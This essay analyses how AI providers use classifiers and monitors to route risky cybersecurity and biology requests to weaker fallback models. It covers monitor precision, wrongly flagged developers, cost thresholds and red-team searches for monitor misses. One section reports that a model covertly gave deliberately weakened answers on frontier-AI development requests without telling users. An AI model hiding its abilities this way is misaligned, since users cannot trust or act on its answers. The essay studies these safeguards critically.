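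OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage gate. A fast classifier checks whether a text concerns cybersecurity, and its threshold is set to catch at least 90% of such content. It passes these texts to a second monitor, a reasoning model that sorts them by risk. This monitor flags harmful actions, such as stealing data, and high-risk "dual-use" work that could serve attack or defence. OpenAI uses the monitor's output to reroute some high-risk traffic, track accounts and find cases for investigation.

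OpenAI tested the monitor on difficult examples, including successful attacks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged and 88.8% of the answers. Only 37.1% of its flags on prompts and 24.1% of those on answers were correct. OpenAI says it accepted this low precision to catch more dangerous content.

At a precision of 24.1%, there are about three wrong flags for every correct one. Rerouting all flagged answers is worthwhile if a correct switch avoids more than about three times the harm that a wrong one causes. That is a modest requirement when the harm is a serious cyberattack. However, the test set was unusually difficult and probably has a different share of dangerous content than real traffic, where precision could be much lower.

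The monitor estimates how risky the text is, not how well GPT-5.2 would handle the request. Deferring to GPT-5.2 is therefore justified only if it is worse at attacks but still good at ordinary work. OpenAI's announcement includes scores for both models.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag security challenges | 77.6% | 67.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.8% | 55.6% |
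| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a command line) | 77.3% | 62.2% |

GPT-5.2 keeps almost all of the ability measured by SWE-Bench Pro, but loses more on Terminal-Bench than on the security challenges. To see how much this matters, suppose the security score is the chance of helping an attacker, one of the other two scores is the chance of helping a legitimate user, and helping an attacker is 50 times as bad as failing a legitimate user.

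For work like SWE-Bench Pro, deferring is then best when the chance that the user is an attacker is between about 0.24% and 1.6%. The system should keep the request with GPT-5.3-Codex below that range and refuse it above. For work like Terminal-Bench, deferring is never best. The system should keep the request if the chance is below about 2% and refuse it otherwise.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the security challenges probably understate the difference between the models. OpenAI was most concerned about long operations that combine many skills. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, one of which simulates a complete attack on a network. If GPT-5.2 is much worse at such attacks, the case for deferring to it is stronger.

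### Wrongly flagged developers

On 12 February 2026, a week after the release, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes how the subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A follow-up comment reports that the problem returned the next day, even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained that false cybersecurity flags were locking people out of the model. The same post quotes a plan for every version of Codex to notify users about the rerouting.

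At least some of the flags apparently came from a bug, which OpenAI seems to have fixed soon afterwards, so they are weak evidence about the threshold OpenAI had chosen. They do show that an unneeded deferral is worse for users when they aren't notified. The subscriber lost some quality and speed, and then had to spend time finding out why.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while the company adjusted its classifiers. It gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix the code or from an attacker. The text of such a request is weak evidence of the user's intentions, so a better text classifier would be of limited help. The program asks people who do high-risk security work to verify their identity, which gives OpenAI other evidence.

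### Extra checks instead of a silent switch

OpenAI added a different procedure for GPT-5.6, which it released in mid-2026. According to an OpenAI help page, some requests about cybersecurity or biology trigger an additional automated check while the user waits. If the check finds the answer safe, the original model's answer continues. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the system can't show the content.

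In some cases, the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use this check. OpenAI states that Codex won't silently switch models through this control. The user therefore decides whether a delay or a weaker answer is worse, so a gate doesn't have to predict it. But a user who chooses Luna may not know how much worse its answer will be.

The checks can also depend on the account's history. After many potentially risky requests, they may temporarily apply to every request the account sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models. This partly deals with dangerous projects spread over hundreds of questions, but a security researcher may also have to wait for answers to questions unrelated to security.

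OpenAI still reroutes some requests automatically. In August 2026, the troubleshooting page for its trusted-access program listed a message telling users that their request had gone to a fallback model, and OpenAI notes there that even approved customers may see it. For developers who use the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and temporary loss of access to a model, rather than a switch to a fallback model.

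It is less clear which models now take over conversations that show distress. ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 models in October 2026, and the entry on this change in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* doesn't mention safety routing. The GPT-5 models from 2025 may therefore no longer do this.

### Anthropic's fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with model switching. Separate classifiers screened for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation*, meaning attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic described this as a far better experience than a refusal. It said it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

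Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens after a classifier blocks a request. The system reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The user can return to Fable 5 at any time, but the original request stays in the conversation and may set off the classifier again. A single unneeded deferral can therefore affect later answers as well.

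Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. This is useful for someone who would rather rewrite a question than get a weaker answer. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

The choice of second model depends on the subject and has changed over time.

| Primary model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Development of frontier language models | Distillation |
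|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Hidden limits, soon replaced by Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, autumn 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers only the two main areas. The rows for Opus 5 and 5.5 come from the help article for those models, where Anthropic explains that Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5 therefore needs no biology fallback and can answer the biology questions that Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 hand over. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has a fallback to Opus 4.8, so Fable's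 cybersecurity requests go directly to Opus 4.8.

This arrangement takes the second model's abilities into account, but only by subject. Anthropic's staff decide which model is suitable for biology as a whole. The classifier then detects whether a request falls in the restricted part of biology, without predicting how Opus 5 would answer it. This resembles the gate with one cut-off per category in the proposed head-to-head test, except that the second model, rather than the cut-off, varies by category. It would work well if Opus 5 were about equally suitable for every restricted biology request.

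The fallback model can have weaker safeguards than the model it replaces. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that an outside partner had found the model's safeguards against harmful cybersecurity requests more robust than those of any other model the partner tested, including Opus 4.8. Falling back to Opus 4.8 can still be right, because it is less able to help with an attack.

Opus's own safeguards may block the request too. Anthropic's verification programs offer vetted security teams and life-science researchers access with looser safeguards. Vetting lowers the chance that the user is malicious, so fewer requests are worth deferring under the cost rule.

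### A safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 had a further safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic disclosed it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to such requests, without telling the user, instead of refusing them or passing them to another model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

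Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling" and described Anthropic as "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by keeping its best model for its own research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same work.

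Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", meaning its terms of use. The day after the launch, it apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. In a post from its developer account on 11 June, reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026), it promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time. Anthropic also warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers.

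Hiding a safeguard helps the operator by giving malicious users no signal that the gate has fired, but it also makes mistakes far more harmful. A developer who sees a notice can use another tool or look for help elsewhere, while one who doesn't may build on a deliberately weakened answer and discover the problem much later, if at all.

The harm also extends to people whose requests the gate never flags. Once researchers know that the model may hide its ability, they have a reason to doubt every disappointing answer about AI development, so the 0.03% figure understates how many people are affected. The simple cost rule would also miss this effect because it treats each request separately.

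### How bad a harmful answer must be

Biology had the broadest visible safeguard. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and has since explained that the classifier had a safety margin, which covered content that was very likely harmless. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The relevant comparison at launch was therefore partly between blocking too broadly and not releasing the model.

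Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version that has fewer safeguards and is meant for vetted users. One reason for caution was a test in which models had to predict how genetic changes to viruses used in gene therapy would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic reports that models of the same class as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein models, although it had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

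The earlier invented example of a weaker safety model can be used to estimate the harm penalty that such a broad gate implies. In that example, deferring cut a malicious user's chance of real help from 0.8 to 0.1 and a legitimate user's chance of a helpful answer from 0.95 to 0.85. Suppose only one in 100,000 biology requests comes from a malicious user. Deferring all biology requests is then better than deferring none if helping the malicious user is at least about 14,300 times as bad as giving one unhelpful answer. Serious help with a biological weapon could easily be that bad, so a gate can be worthwhile even if almost all the requests it defers are legitimate.

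This calculation covers biology requests as a whole. As with the protein question, if the classifier can recognise a request to explain a blood test as harmless, deferring it is not justified, however large the harm penalty.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which content the classifier should allow, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, while requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to Opus 5.

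If the new classifier still catches nearly everything it should, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. In the invented example, removing 85% of the harmless deferrals would lower the required harm penalty from about 14,300 to about 2,100. Anthropic says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Without knowing how many dangerous requests each version misses, an outsider can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

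When a classifier for biology, distillation or frontier-model development blocks a request before any answer appears, Anthropic charges for the request to discourage coordinated attacks. It doesn't charge for such blocks in other areas, because those three classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. This implies that the cybersecurity classifier had a higher rate. Anthropic also tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity work, although Fable 5 can help with routine tasks.

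### What the fallback rates measure

The launch figure of under 5% counts sessions, not requests, so the rate per request could be much lower. If a session had 20 requests and each had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9% of sessions would include a fallback.

The average also hides large differences between users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them led to a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%, even though the product would be almost useless to biologists who needed Fable 5. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development.

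Outside testers who run benchmarks know exactly which questions they asked, but none appears to have published a fallback rate. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. The combination scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 alone, the next-best model, but the combined score doesn't show how many of the answers came from Opus.

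Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks with its safeguards on, and that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. If these two also share an underlying model, this suggests that the safeguards lowered the score by less than a percentage point. The difference is probably larger on cybersecurity and protein design, but for these Anthropic reports Mythos 5.2's score in place of Fable 5.2's, so the published numbers reflect what the underlying model can do rather than what an ordinary user would get.

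Both companies have also tested how well their gates resist misuse. In Anthropic's launch evaluation, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. OpenAI had testers spend 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that its cyber monitor failed to flag. OpenAI reports that the testers submitted 279 cases and that experts confirmed 132 of them as misses. The monitor therefore had gaps, but this test doesn't measure how often it fails in normal use, because the testers were searching for failures.

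In both tests, the system blocked flagged content instead of passing it to a second model. The results therefore cover only the gate, but the total harm also includes any harmful answers that Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.2 would have given after a switch.

Anthropic could measure the effect of the whole system because it keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. For a sample of flagged requests, it could generate the answers Mythos 5 would have given and have graders compare them with Opus's answers for harm and helpfulness. Graders could also check answers to a sample of unflagged requests to estimate the harm that the classifiers miss. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison, so outsiders know roughly how often one of these gates triggers a switch, but not how often switching models improves the answer.
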